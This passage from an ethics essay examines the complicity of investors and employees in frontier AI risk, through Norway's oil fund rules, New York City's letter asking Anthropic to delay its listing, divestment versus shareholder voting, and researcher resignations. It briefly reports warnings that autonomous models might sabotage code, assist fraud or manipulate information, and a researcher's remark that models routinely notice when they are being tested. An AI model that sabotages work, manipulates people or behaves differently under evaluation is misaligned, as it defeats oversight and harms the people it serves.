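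A Council on Ethics, with five members and its own staff, investigates companies. Until November 2025 it could recommend that the fund exclude a company or, in doubtful cases, place it under observation, which means keeping the shares and monitoring the company. Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, made the final decision, and the Council published its reasons.

The word "risk" lets the Council act without proving that a company has done anything wrong. The Graver Committee argued that assessing risk meant forecasting future conduct, which could not be done with certainty, and that more serious wrongs called for more diligence. The fund can sell its shares even when doubt would require a criminal court to acquit the company, because no company has a right to the fund's money.

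This makes the test easier to apply to frontier AI than most of the legal tests. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) do not mention AI, but their list of wrongs ends with "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms". If exposing the public to an unjustified danger is such a violation, the Council would have to establish only that there was too great a chance that a developer was doing so, not that it actually was. Disagreement between experts like Hubinger and LeCun would then be a reason to look harder at the company, and not automatically a defence. The Council would still have to decide how much danger is justified, without help from the guidelines.

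### Caterpillar and the pause

In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in five Israeli companies and the American manufacturer Caterpillar, whose bulldozers had demolished homes in Gaza. The American government objected strongly. Bloomberg Law's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reports that the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared the decision would become a "template" for excluding technology companies, in which the fund held as much as $230 billion. If a manufacturer could be complicit in how an army used its bulldozers, a company that supplied the same army with computing might be complicit too.

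A UN investigator's report had accused Amazon, Microsoft and Google's owner, Alphabet, of giving Israel's government broad access to their cloud and AI services. According to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025), Stoltenberg said the Council planned to examine such companies soon. He argued that selling them would stop the fund from being a broad index fund and could threaten the welfare state, since the fund pays for about a quarter of the national budget. On 4 November parliament voted 85 to 17 to change the rules. Arild Hermstad, who leads the Greens, said the change meant that if you are a big enough company, you "can do whatever you want".

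Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the Council in protest, said the technology holdings had never been at risk and that the decision "had no root in reality" (Bloomberg Law, *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says*, 2025). However, the pensions magazine IPE reports that the Council had written earlier that year that it was investigating several technology companies. Those investigations might not have led the Council to recommend exclusion, and Norges Bank could have rejected a recommendation. Microsoft had also cut off some of the Israeli military's services in September, which would have counted in its favour under the Graver Committee's forward-looking test. Stoltenberg was probably right that exclusion was possible, but it is much less clear that it was likely.

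The $230 billion also overstates what was at stake. A fund that sells shares gets their price and can buy others, so what it risks is the difference in returns. If the shares it gave up did five percentage points better than their replacements over the next year, the cost would be:

$$\$230 \text{ billion} \times 5\% = \$11.5 \text{ billion}$$

That is a little over half a per cent of a $2.1 trillion fund, but it is a lot of money. The gap could recur every year, though it could also reverse. Selling so much stock quickly would add a further cost.

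Since the pause, the Council has passed its findings to Norges Bank privately. The bank can talk to companies, vote its shares or sell them for its own reasons, but it can't exclude a company on ethical grounds.

### The Gjedrem committee's answer

The government asked a committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, to review the whole system. In its report of 15 October 2026, NOU 2026: 11, the committee proposed keeping ethical exclusion but making it harder to use. As NHH explains, the Council would still assess companies but no longer recommend what to do about them. Norges Bank would normally try to influence a company first, and could exclude it if that failed. The committee would also let the fund invest in nuclear-weapons producers from allied countries such as the United States, because Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent.

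Two further proposals matter more for AI. *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026) reports that the first would sometimes let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones, because the committee believes extensive exclusions could restrict the fund's choices and weaken its long-term returns. According to *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* (Schjerva, 2026), under the second, companies would normally not be excluded for selling generic products, even if the customer uses them for gross violations.

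Schjerva calls the first of these "too big to exclude". The larger a company is, the more its exclusion would distort the fund, and the safer it is from this strongest sanction. The committee also wants the bank to consider political retaliation, which in the worst case could shut the fund out of a market. Schjerva replies that this rewards threats and gives companies from powerful countries protection that others lack. Amnesty International's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* calls the package the most serious step backwards for the fund's human rights safeguards in twenty years. It warns that a company could remain in the portfolio even after talks with it had failed.

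A company's size is a poor reason to deny that owning its shares is complicity. If owning shares in a small company that helps a government spy on civilians is complicity, so is owning shares in a large one that does the same. But giving up a large company's shares costs future pensioners more, which can be a reason to keep them despite the complicity. Lepora and Goodin's distinction between being complicit and acting wrongly fits the committee's position quite well, since the committee says the fund is obliged both to provide for Norwegians and to avoid contributing to serious wrongs.

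Lepora and Goodin would also want the fund to admit its contribution and explain why it was staying. The new system would make that difficult. *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026) reports that the Council's advice to the bank would not be public. The bank would still publish its reasons for excluding a company, but if it kept one despite a damning assessment, the public might never find out.

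The rule about generic products is easier to defend, since it protects the maker of an ordinary router or bulldozer. But it needs the word "normally", because Zyklon B was also a generic product. The rule would not clearly protect Microsoft if its engineers did adapt Azure to the needs of Unit 8200, or Nvidia when it guarantees one developer's leases.

*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the proposals are not yet law and will go to public consultation before the government decides what to put forward. The right-wing Progress Party welcomed them, while the Greens and the Socialist Left, on whom the government depends for its budget, were furious about the nuclear proposal. According to a report by Norway's trade union confederation, LO (2026), Stoltenberg has given an assurance that the new framework will be based on the UN Guiding Principles.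 Under those principles, a small shareholder is usually only linked to a company's wrongs, which fits the committee's preference for trying to influence companies first.

### Does an index investor take part?

The Graver Committee assumed that an investor decides whether to own a particular company, whereas an index investor decides to own a whole list of companies. Whether that counts as taking part in what the companies do depends partly on one's view of shareholders in general.

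In *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability*, Kutz (2000) discusses shareholders alongside criminal accomplices because both raise the question of when someone should be legally responsible for what others do. He thinks legal liability has to be more definite than moral accountability, since people can't plan their lives if they can't predict when the state will penalise them. But he argues that the law is based on a mistaken view of how groups relate to their members.

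Under limited liability, if a company worth $10 billion does $50 billion of damage, its shareholders can lose at most their $10 billion, and the victims bear the other $40 billion. The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders should cover such a shortfall in proportion to their holdings, so that someone with 1% of the shares would owe $400 million. Their rule fits Kutz's Complicity Principle because it makes shareholders answer for what the company did without requiring that each of them caused it, though no such rule could compensate anyone for human extinction.

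But the Complicity Principle applies only to people who intentionally take part. A venture capitalist who buys new shares so that a developer can train its next model has a participatory intention. A saver in an index fund does not, because her investment would make just as much sense if the developer dropped out of the index. Nor does Norway, if it wants only the market's return.

Lepora and Goodin require less than Kutz for complicity, but they still require a contribution, and an index fund mostly buys shares from other investors, which gives the developer no money. But a fund that buys a company's bonds when they are issued lends it money directly, and some index funds buy new shares at a listing. Predictable buying also helps companies indirectly, because early investors will pay more for new shares if they know that index funds must soon buy some of them. In this respect index funds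 resemble the firm that promised to use the next road.

Nobody at the fund picked the developer's shares, as the saver can point out, but somebody chose the rule that led the fund to buy them. The Norwegian government's *Executive summary* attributes about 97% of the fund's value to the money paid in and the return on a benchmark index that the Ministry of Finance sets. Norway has been removing tobacco and coal companies from its investments for years, so it plainly doesn't regard the index as beyond its control. A person who programs a machine to buy everything is responsible for not including exceptions. Individual savers have less choice, and some have none because their employer offers only one fund.

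Shares also carry votes. A fund that votes against making a developer publish its safety tests has itself acted to keep them secret, and it can't blame the index for that. In 2003 Norway's fund owned 0.2–0.4% of the markets it invested in. It now owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, which is enough for companies to listen. People who save through a fund usually can't vote, because the fund manager casts the votes.

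The example of the robber's children shows that taking profits from a wrong isn't complicity in itself, although someone who has benefited may owe something to the victims. The case against an ordinary index saver is very weak. It is stronger against whoever writes the rule and casts the votes, and stronger still if they have a damning assessment on file.

### Ten thousand dollars in the index

An index fund normally holds each company in proportion to the market value of its tradable shares, so a saver's exposure to AI grows as AI companies become more valuable. The Irish Times reported in November 2025 that the seven largest American technology companies made up more than 15% of the Norwegian fund's shares. At those weights:

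| Where the saver puts $10,000 | Share in large technology companies | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fund's shares only | More than 15% | More than $1,500 |
| The whole fund, including bonds and property | $230 billion of $2.1 trillion, or 11% | About $1,100 |
| The S&P 500, an index of large American companies | About a third | About $3,300 |

These stakes cover more than frontier AI. The seven companies are usually Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Tesla. Apple mostly sells phones, and much of Alphabet's income comes from advertising. But the figures leave out chip makers such as TSMC and ASML.

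Even so, $1,500 is a noticeable part of someone's savings, but it has almost no effect on any company. A saver with $300 in a company worth $3 trillion owns one ten-billionth of it. Tiny contributions add up in Glover's bandit example, but each bandit took a bean. If the saver's $300 went to another investor rather than to the company, it isn't clear that she has taken anything.

Index providers used to wait for a scheduled review before adding a new company, and the S&P 500 has traditionally required a year of trading. Under fast-entry rules, providers such as FTSE Russell and MSCI can add a very large new company within about ten trading days. Funds that track the index then have to buy its shares, whatever their managers think of the price or the company.

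The first purchase may be small, because most indexes count only the shares that the public can trade. Take a company worth $1.5 trillion that has sold about $81 billion of shares, as Anthropic had at its listing, and suppose that the tradable shares of all the companies in a global index are worth $100 trillion. The saver's $10,000 would then include:

$$\$10{,}000 \times \frac{\$81 \text{ billion}}{\$100 \text{ trillion}} \approx \$8$$

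If all the company's shares later became tradable, her stake would rise to nearly $150. She would have become a part-owner of a frontier developer without making any decisions after opening the account.

### The universal owner

An investor who owns a bit of everything may have a good reason to care about AI risk without being complicit in it. Robert Monks and Nell Minow, two American campaigners for shareholders' rights, called such investors universal owners in the 1990s. James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the idea in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). If a factory saves money by polluting a river, its shareholders gain, but a universal owner also owns part of the fishery and the water company downstream, and may lose more on those than it makes on the factory. The Graver Committee used the same argument in 2003 to explain why the fund should discourage companies from passing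 costs on to others.

Suppose a hasty release would make AI companies 5% more valuable but carries a 1% chance of destroying everything. An investor who owns only AI companies comes out about 4% ahead on average. An investor with 15% of its money in them gains only 0.75% if all goes well, which does not make up for the 1% chance of losing the lot:

$$0.99 \times 1.0075 \approx 0.997$$

It therefore has a financial reason to oppose the release, and could vote accordingly.

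This gives the owner a motive for prudence but doesn't show that the owner is responsible for the danger. A fire insurer wants fewer fires although it starts none. The same motive can also favour taking the risk. If the release also made every other company 2% more valuable, the owner would have an expected gain of about 1.4% and, on financial grounds, should favour it despite a 1% chance of killing everyone. In the owner's accounts, human extinction is a loss of 100%, no worse than a total market collapse that everybody survives. Someone who believes that people have a right not to be exposed to such a risk will want investors to oppose the release even when it is profitable.

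Most universal owners are also intermediaries who invest other people's money. In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argue that index fund managers have too little incentive to press companies to change. The manager pays for the work, its clients get nearly all the benefit, and rivals that track the same index benefit equally without paying. Managers also want business from the companies they would criticise, and they fear a political backlash if they look too powerful.

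If a campaign for better AI safety raised the value of a $100 trillion market by 0.01%, or $10 billion, a manager whose clients own 5% of the market would have made them $500 million. If the manager charges them 0.05% a year, its annual income would rise by $250,000, which might pay for one or two members of staff. Norway, which owns 1.5% of the market, would gain $150 million and keep it all.

Norway therefore has a much stronger reason to act than a commercial manager does, but the people who run its fund may not feel that incentive. The Graver Committee noted that Norges Bank was judged by how far it beat the benchmark. A campaign that lifts the whole market also lifts the benchmark, so it doesn't improve the bank's measured performance. The committee wanted the ministry to require the bank to report regularly on its work as an owner. Gjedrem's proposals would make such reports more important,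 because the bank would be responsible both for trying to influence a company and for deciding when that effort had failed.

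## New York City's pension funds: selling shares or using them

In October 2026 New York City's pension funds owned almost none of Anthropic, but they expected to own more once it listed because they invest through an index, much like Norway's fund. Mark Levine, the city's comptroller, asked the company to delay its listing until it had dealt with the dangers it was warning about. Anthropic listed five weeks later.

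### The comptroller's letter

The comptroller is New York City's elected chief financial officer and oversees five pension funds for teachers, police officers, firefighters and other city workers. According to 东方财富网's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026), the funds managed $330 billion for more than 750,000 people at the end of August. About $7 million of that was tied to Anthropic, or roughly $9 per person.

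Levine wrote to Dario Amodei on 14 October. Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, and Levine argued that the same caution should apply to the timing of a share sale (AFP, *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO*, 2026). He also cited Anthropic's own warnings that autonomous models might sabotage code, assist fraud or manipulate information (方, *Anthropic 拚 2 兆美元 IPO 紐約審計長警告 AI 風險*, 2026).

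Levine was also worried about money. CIO's *Mark Levine's Priorities at the NYC Pension System* quotes him as calling the protection of members' retirement assets his "No. 1 obligation". A catastrophic safety failure after the listing could badly damage the share price, and the funds would own more of the company by then because they invest in the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the American stock market. If they have $100 billion in the index and its companies' tradable shares are worth $70 trillion in total, a new company with $94 billion of tradable shares would take up about $130 million of the funds' money, nearly twenty times their earlier stake.

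Delaying the listing would have protected pensioners more than the public, because Anthropic could have kept training models with private money, as it had for years. But the listing raised about $117 billion, roughly an eighth of what the company has committed to spend on computing and infrastructure, so waiting might have slowed the company somewhat.

Anthropic responded to Levine, opening a line of communication with him by 16 October, according to a post relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). The day before, Anthropic had announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would get the same access as an employee to assess the risks of its models. Levine's letter probably didn't prompt this, since such access takes time to arrange and 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026) describes the arrangement as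 a first step in carrying out earlier commitments. Levine evidently wasn't satisfied, because he repeated his warnings in early November, as Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026) reports.

The company knew that the funds would buy its shares whatever it told him, which weakened his position. His own spokesperson had said that they would automatically become long-term investors when Anthropic joined the index.

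### Where the money went

Anthropic's pricing notice (2026), dated 18 November, gave the banks running the sale an option to buy another 147 million shares from the company at $83, on top of the original 980 million. They used it in full, so the final total is higher than the $81 billion reported at first. Anthropic's closing announcement (2026) gives these figures:

| What was for sale | Number of shares | Proceeds before fees | Who received the money |
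| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New shares, to the public | 1,103,351,354 | $91.6 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing shares, to the public | 23,648,646 | About $2 billion | Shareholders who sold |
| New shares, privately to seven companies | 313,253,007 | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |

The seven private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC. Most of them already supplied Anthropic in some way, so they now contribute money as well as equipment. Not all of that money was extra. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Google had earlier agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain conditions. Google's purchase of about $10 billion of shares mainly turned part of that conditional promise into cash, reducing the promise to $10 billion.

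Investors buy new shares from a company in the primary market and existing shares from one another in the secondary market. Anthropic's public offering included both kinds of shares. Of every $10,000 invested, about $9,790 went to Anthropic and about $210 to the selling shareholders, before fees.

Anthropic receives no money when an investor resells its shares. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day. An investor who had bought 100 shares in the offering and sold them at that price received $9,717 from the buyer, making a profit of $1,417.

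Secondary trading still helps a company a little, through the share price. A higher price lets the company raise a given sum by issuing fewer shares. It also makes the shares that it gives to employees as pay more valuable. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion will issue $15 billion of new shares over the next year, $10 billion to investors and $5 billion to staff. Someone buys $10,000 of its existing shares, and this raises the value of the whole company by $10,000. The shares it is about to issue are then worth more by:

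$$\$15 \text{ billion} \times \frac{\$10{,}000}{\$1.5 \text{ trillion}} = \$100$$

On these assumptions, a dollar spent on existing shares is worth about a cent to the company, compared with nearly a dollar for new ones. The cent is a rough guess, because nobody knows exactly how far one purchase moves the price or how long the effect lasts. But the true figure would have to be nearly a hundred times larger for the two kinds of purchase to help the company equally. Selling has the opposite effect, so a fund that sells $10,000 of shares costs the company about $100, or less if other buyers soon push the price back up.

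Refusing to buy new shares has less effect than this suggests, though. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, notes that the price was above the company's planned range, which suggests that there were plenty of buyers. If a pension fund had turned down $100 million of shares, other investors would almost certainly have bought them at about the same price. Someone who judges a purchase only by the difference it makes will therefore see buying new shares as much the same as buying old ones. The distinction matters much more on Lepora and Goodin's account, because only the buyer of new shares makes a direct contribution.

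### Selling to someone else

An investor might sell its shares to end its own part in a wrong, or to make the wrong less likely. The Graver Committee in Norway had the first aim, which doesn't depend on the sale affecting the company.

But shares can't be sold without a buyer. During the campaign against apartheid, South Africa's system of white rule, the philosopher Steven Cahn pointed out that if holding a company's shares is wrong, selling them seems to involve the buyer in the same wrong. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the buyer is free to refuse, could have bought the shares from anyone, and may honestly think the company is harmless. Similarly, people don't blame a man for leaving a gang just because the gang then recruits a replacement. But since a sale takes no money out of the company, a seller who claims to have reduced the harm needs another explanation of how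 the sale did so.

The usual explanation is that mass selling lowers the share price. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan tested this in a 1999 study of the South African boycott by tracking share prices around the dates when investors announced sales, legislators imposed restrictions or companies pulled out of the country. They found no noticeable reaction in the share prices of American banks and companies with South African business, or in South Africa's own markets. They also found weak evidence that institutions increased their holdings in companies that had left.

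This is partly because South Africa was a small part of most of these companies' business. If it accounted for 1% of a company's value, losing all of it would lower the share price by only 1%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading. The study therefore can't show what would happen to a company whose main business was the target, as Anthropic's would be. Share prices also don't measure the boycott's political effects. The campaign kept apartheid in the news, and in 1986 Congress imposed sanctions over President Reagan's veto.

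Refusing new loans seems to have hurt South Africa more than selling shares did. In mid-1985 the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. The currency collapsed, and by September the government had frozen repayments on much of its foreign debt. Chase was worried about unrest and losing its money as well as its reputation, so this wasn't purely a moral protest. The episode still shows that a borrower depends much more on its lenders than a company does on the people who trade its existing shares.

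Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen approached the question from theory in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. When some investors shun a company, the others have to hold more of it than they otherwise would, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. That raises the company's cost of capital, meaning the return it has to offer to attract money. In a simplified version of their model, the increase is:

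$$\text{increase} = P \times \frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here *s* is the fraction of all investors' money that belongs to investors who refuse to hold the company's shares, and *P* is the part of the company's expected return that pays investors for risks they can't offset by holding other shares. If *P* is 0.25 percentage points and *s* is 2%, the cost of capital rises by about 0.005 percentage points, which is too little to make any company cancel a project. If *s* is 80%, it rises by a full percentage point. Berk and van Binsbergen similarly estimate that *s* would have to be more than 80% to have an effect of that size.

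*P* is larger for a company that makes up more of the market, so shunning the largest AI companies would matter more than shunning a small tobacco firm. But even if *P* were four times as large, a 2% boycott would add only about 0.02 points. Pension funds that sell AI shares are therefore unlikely to slow AI development much.

### Staying to vote

In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared selling shares with voting them, using Hirschman's terms for the two strategies. In their model, companies can choose a cleaner but costlier method, and investors care at least slightly about other people. Selling achieves little because investors who care less buy the shares. Voting works much better because each shareholder bears only a tiny part of the cost, so even those who care only slightly will vote for the cleaner method.

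Suppose more safety testing would cost a developer $1 billion and spare the public $3 billion of expected harm. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $1,000. Even if she weighs a dollar of harm to others at a thousandth of a dollar of her own, the harm counts for $3 million in her decision, so she should vote for the tests if her vote might decide the matter. Voting produces the right outcome when most shareholders care even this much, but fails when most are entirely selfish. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales find that selling does more good in that case, though usually not enough.

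In practice, engagement often happens in private meetings, and the company can refuse. *Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, examines one large investor's records. Between 1999 and 2009 the investor pressed 613 American companies on environmental, social and governance matters in 2,152 engagements, and succeeded in 18% of them. In the year after an engagement began, the companies that agreed did about 7% better than comparable ones, while those that refused did about the same as the rest of the market.

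The investor didn't choose its targets at random, and companies that were already improving may have been readier to agree, so the higher returns don't prove that engagement makes money. Many of the requests were also fairly modest, so the 18% success rate doesn't mean that an investor has an 18% chance of persuading a developer to stop training its next model. But it does suggest that asking can work, and the study found that requests succeeded more often when the company cared about its reputation and several investors asked together.

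### Founders who can't lose a vote

The voting model works only if a majority of shareholders can decide something, which they can't at Anthropic, at least on general matters. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, explains that seven people, including Amodei, belong to a company that holds one special share carrying 50.1% of the votes, which leaves 49.9% for all the other shareholders together. If every pension fund, index fund and supplier voted for stricter safety tests and those seven voted against them, the proposal would fail.

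Meta has a similar structure, with Mark Zuckerberg holding about 61% of the votes. In 2024 a proposal for a report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI won only about 17% at Meta. If Zuckerberg voted against it, that was at least 43% of everyone else's votes, so a controlling founder can make quite strong opposition to management look negligible. The same year, proposals for more openness about the use of AI got 37.5% at Apple and 43.3% at Netflix, where no founder has such control. The comparison is rough because the proposals differed, and none of them dealt with catastrophic risk.

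Levine had already objected to founder control in May 2026, when he, the New York State comptroller and the head of CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, wrote to the executives of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The three investors together managed more than $1 trillion. The New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (2026) describes the reported plans as the most favourable to management ever seen in an American listing of that size. CIO notes the investors' concern that Elon Musk would have outsized control. The timing was sensible because a company has more reason to listen to investors before it raises money from them than after.

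Founder control can help safety, because a founder who can't lose a vote can delay a profitable model without fear of being thrown out by shareholders who want quicker returns. At the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and said the company "will not bend to either business nor political pressure". Whether that is reassuring or worrying depends on whether the shareholders are greedier or more careful than Amodei. Levine was asking for more caution, and Anthropic did not give in to him.

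Anthropic also has an independent trust that can appoint a majority of its directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Investors who want stricter safeguards may therefore do better to take their case to the trust than to contest shareholder votes they can't win. They could ask the trust what evidence would make the directors it appoints hold back a model. They could also cite the prospectus, in which Anthropic says it may slow or stop development if the risks exceed its safeguards.

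Investors can have influence without votes, though they don't always use it to urge caution. Stokel-Walker recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and that he was back within four days after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The reasons for the dismissal are still in dispute, so his return wasn't necessarily a defeat for safety, but it shows that investors can have power over a developer that needs them.

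### When engagement is only a reason to hold

Levine sometimes keeps shares in a company he disapproves of. In early 2026 he asked Palantir, a data-analysis company, for an independent review of the human rights risks of its work for American immigration enforcement. *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry* (2026) reports that the city's funds had $457 million invested in the company. The request was specific and public, so anyone can check whether Palantir agreed to it. If Palantir refuses and the funds do nothing more, it becomes harder each year to argue that their shares give them influence.

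About four out of five engagements in the study by Dimson, Karakaş and Li failed, according to the investor's own records. An investor that keeps its shares to change a company therefore needs to decide in advance when it will give up, which the MSF sections that stayed in the Rwandan camps did not do. A fund might choose the annual meeting after next, or the release of a model whose safety tests the developer refuses to publish.

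A fund's voting record is often the easiest way to tell whether it is serious about engagement. A fund that says it is engaging on safety but votes against every proposal to disclose safety tests is using the word as an excuse, unless it can explain what was wrong with each proposal. The size of its holding is another clue. A shareholder doesn't need hundreds of millions of dollars in shares to speak at a meeting or put forward a proposal, because companies have traditionally had to accept proposals from small holders. More shares bring more votes, but the extra votes can't change the result where the founders hold 50.1% of the votes.

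Buying new shares is harder to defend as engagement. An investor who thinks a developer is wrongly endangering the public, but buys new shares in the hope of influencing it, helps fund the training of its next model and may not gain any influence. The purchase might be justified if it gave the investor real power, such as a board seat or a right to see test results before each release, but ordinary buyers in a public offering don't get either of these.

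Selling is easiest to defend when an investor has tried to change a company and failed, or could never have succeeded because of how votes are allocated. It is also reasonable for someone who doesn't want to profit from what the company does. A pension fund has less freedom to do this than a private investor, since the money belongs to its members, and some of them may think AI is beneficial. Investors also avoid some companies for purely financial reasons. Traders Union's *North Carolina pension fund favors AI investments over SpaceX IPO* reports that North Carolina's fund avoided investing directly in SpaceX because it thought the shares were too expensive, while committing $250 million to Anthropic, a stake now worth more than $600 million. If Anthropic is doing wrong, avoiding SpaceX because of its price does not excuse that commitment.

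The trustees of New York's funds could give Levine's next letter more force by announcing that they will make an exception to the index and leave Anthropic out until, say, METR has published what it found. On the earlier assumptions, the funds would give up a $130 million holding. If Anthropic's shares then did 20 percentage points better than the rest of the market, the funds would miss out on $26 million, or 0.026% of their $100 billion in the index. Pensioners would hardly notice the difference, and nor would Anthropic unless the other large funds that objected to SpaceX's plans did the same.

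## A resignation from Anthropic: whether to leave

An engineer who resigns from Anthropic deprives the company of her labour, whereas a pension fund that sells its shares takes nothing out of it. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Two senior colleagues who stayed at the company replied publicly that he was largely right about the danger.

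### Coxon's reasons

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and thought neither was acting responsibly. Nolan reports that he faulted them for different things. OpenAI's staff, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, in his view, understood the stakes but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves to develop such systems.

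In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He had worked there for only four months, and outsiders can judge a prediction about commercial pressure nearly as well as he can. His remarks about the models draw more on what he saw at work. He said models noticing when someone is testing them had become "just a daily fact" of the job.

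Evan Hubinger, who shares Coxon's fear of extinction, added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Samuel Marks's point about rivals and commercial pressure explains why companies carry on, but does not show that they should.

Coxon and Hubinger could agree completely about the danger and both be right about what to do, because they had different jobs. Coxon was helping to make the next model more capable, while Hubinger leads research on getting models to do what people intend. A high risk of catastrophe is a strong reason to stop doing Coxon's job, but it may be a reason to keep doing Hubinger's.

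### Leaving over a military contract

Several people left Google in 2026 for a reason that doesn't depend on any forecast of extinction. In April the company signed a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon for classified work. Biddle (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, one of those who left, for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Liguori had joined Google DeepMind as a research engineer in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. Google's cloud contract with Israel already troubled her. She stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October because she didn't want to help a company that would help kill people.

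Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent the deal and left after Google signed it. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) objects that the contract contains no binding restriction on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security at Google, also resigned. Business Today (2026) quotes him as saying he is a pacifist and decided long ago not to work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare.

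If these three were right to object, they had a more definite wrong to point to than Coxon did. Google had signed a military contract, and armies kill people. Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, defended working with governments as a way to make sure democratic values prevail. The work is classified, so critics of the deal may never learn whether Google's AI helped choose a particular target.

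Liguori's contribution is also less direct than Coxon's. If she had worked only on electricity grids, her work would have made sense without the Pentagon, so on Kutz's account she would not have been taking part in a military project. She could still decline to strengthen a company whose other work she thought was wrong. She also did not see AI's future as a separate issue, and in her farewell letter she called the race to deploy AI agents in today's society a terrible idea.

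### George the chemist

Mayrhofer's refusal resembles a famous example from the philosopher Bernard Williams in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry but can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that if George refuses, the post will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will push the research faster. He admits that he wants George partly because this other man's zeal alarms him.

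In Glover's example of a weapons scientist, refusing the job achieves nothing because a replacement would do the same work. In Williams's example, George's replacement would advance the weapons faster, so refusing does harm. If only results matter, George should clearly take the job, which would also leave his family better off.

Williams thought this answer was wrong and objected to the idea that it was obvious. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons, yet the calculation counts his opposition only as some unhappiness to set against other people's gains. It also means that the keener his rival is to make weapons, the stronger George's duty is to make them himself. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between what a person does and the convictions he lives by. He thought people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves,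 which differs from their responsibility for what others do after they refuse.

An obvious objection is that George is being self-indulgent. Anyone the weapons might kill would surely prefer that George take the job, because he would work more slowly, and wouldn't care how he felt about himself. Williams later answered that a person can refuse because he is against the weapons, without thinking about his own purity. That answers the charge of self-indulgence, but George's refusal would still leave the people at risk worse off.

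Williams did not think integrity always outweighs consequences. In a companion example, a traveller finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if the traveller kills one. Williams thought the traveller probably should. An engineer who knew that her work at an AI company would prevent a catastrophe would have at least as strong a reason to do it. But the engineer is less certain than the traveller, who can see the captives and has a definite offer. She is relying on a theory about what several companies will do over several years.

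### If careful people don't build it

Anthropic's theory, as Coxon describes it, is that someone will build extremely powerful AI, so it had better be people who worry about it. This is close to the older chemist's argument, but George's choice differs from the company's in three important ways.

George would do good by working slowly. A careful AI company can't work slowly if it also wants to develop the most powerful systems before its rivals, so it has to combine George's scruples with the zeal of the man who would otherwise take his job.

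George would also take a job that someone else would otherwise fill, whereas founding an AI company adds a competitor without replacing one. OpenAI went on building models after Anthropic's founders left in 2021. OpenAI's founders had started it in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google to develop AI alone. The founders of each new company may sincerely believe that theirs is the careful one.

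A made-up example shows what this can cost. Suppose a careless developer with no competition would run a 12% risk of catastrophe. A careful company enters the race, has an even chance of winning, and would run a risk of only 6%. But competition makes the careless developer hurry, which raises its risk to 18%. The overall risk is then:

$$0.5 \times 6\% + 0.5 \times 18\% = 12\%$$

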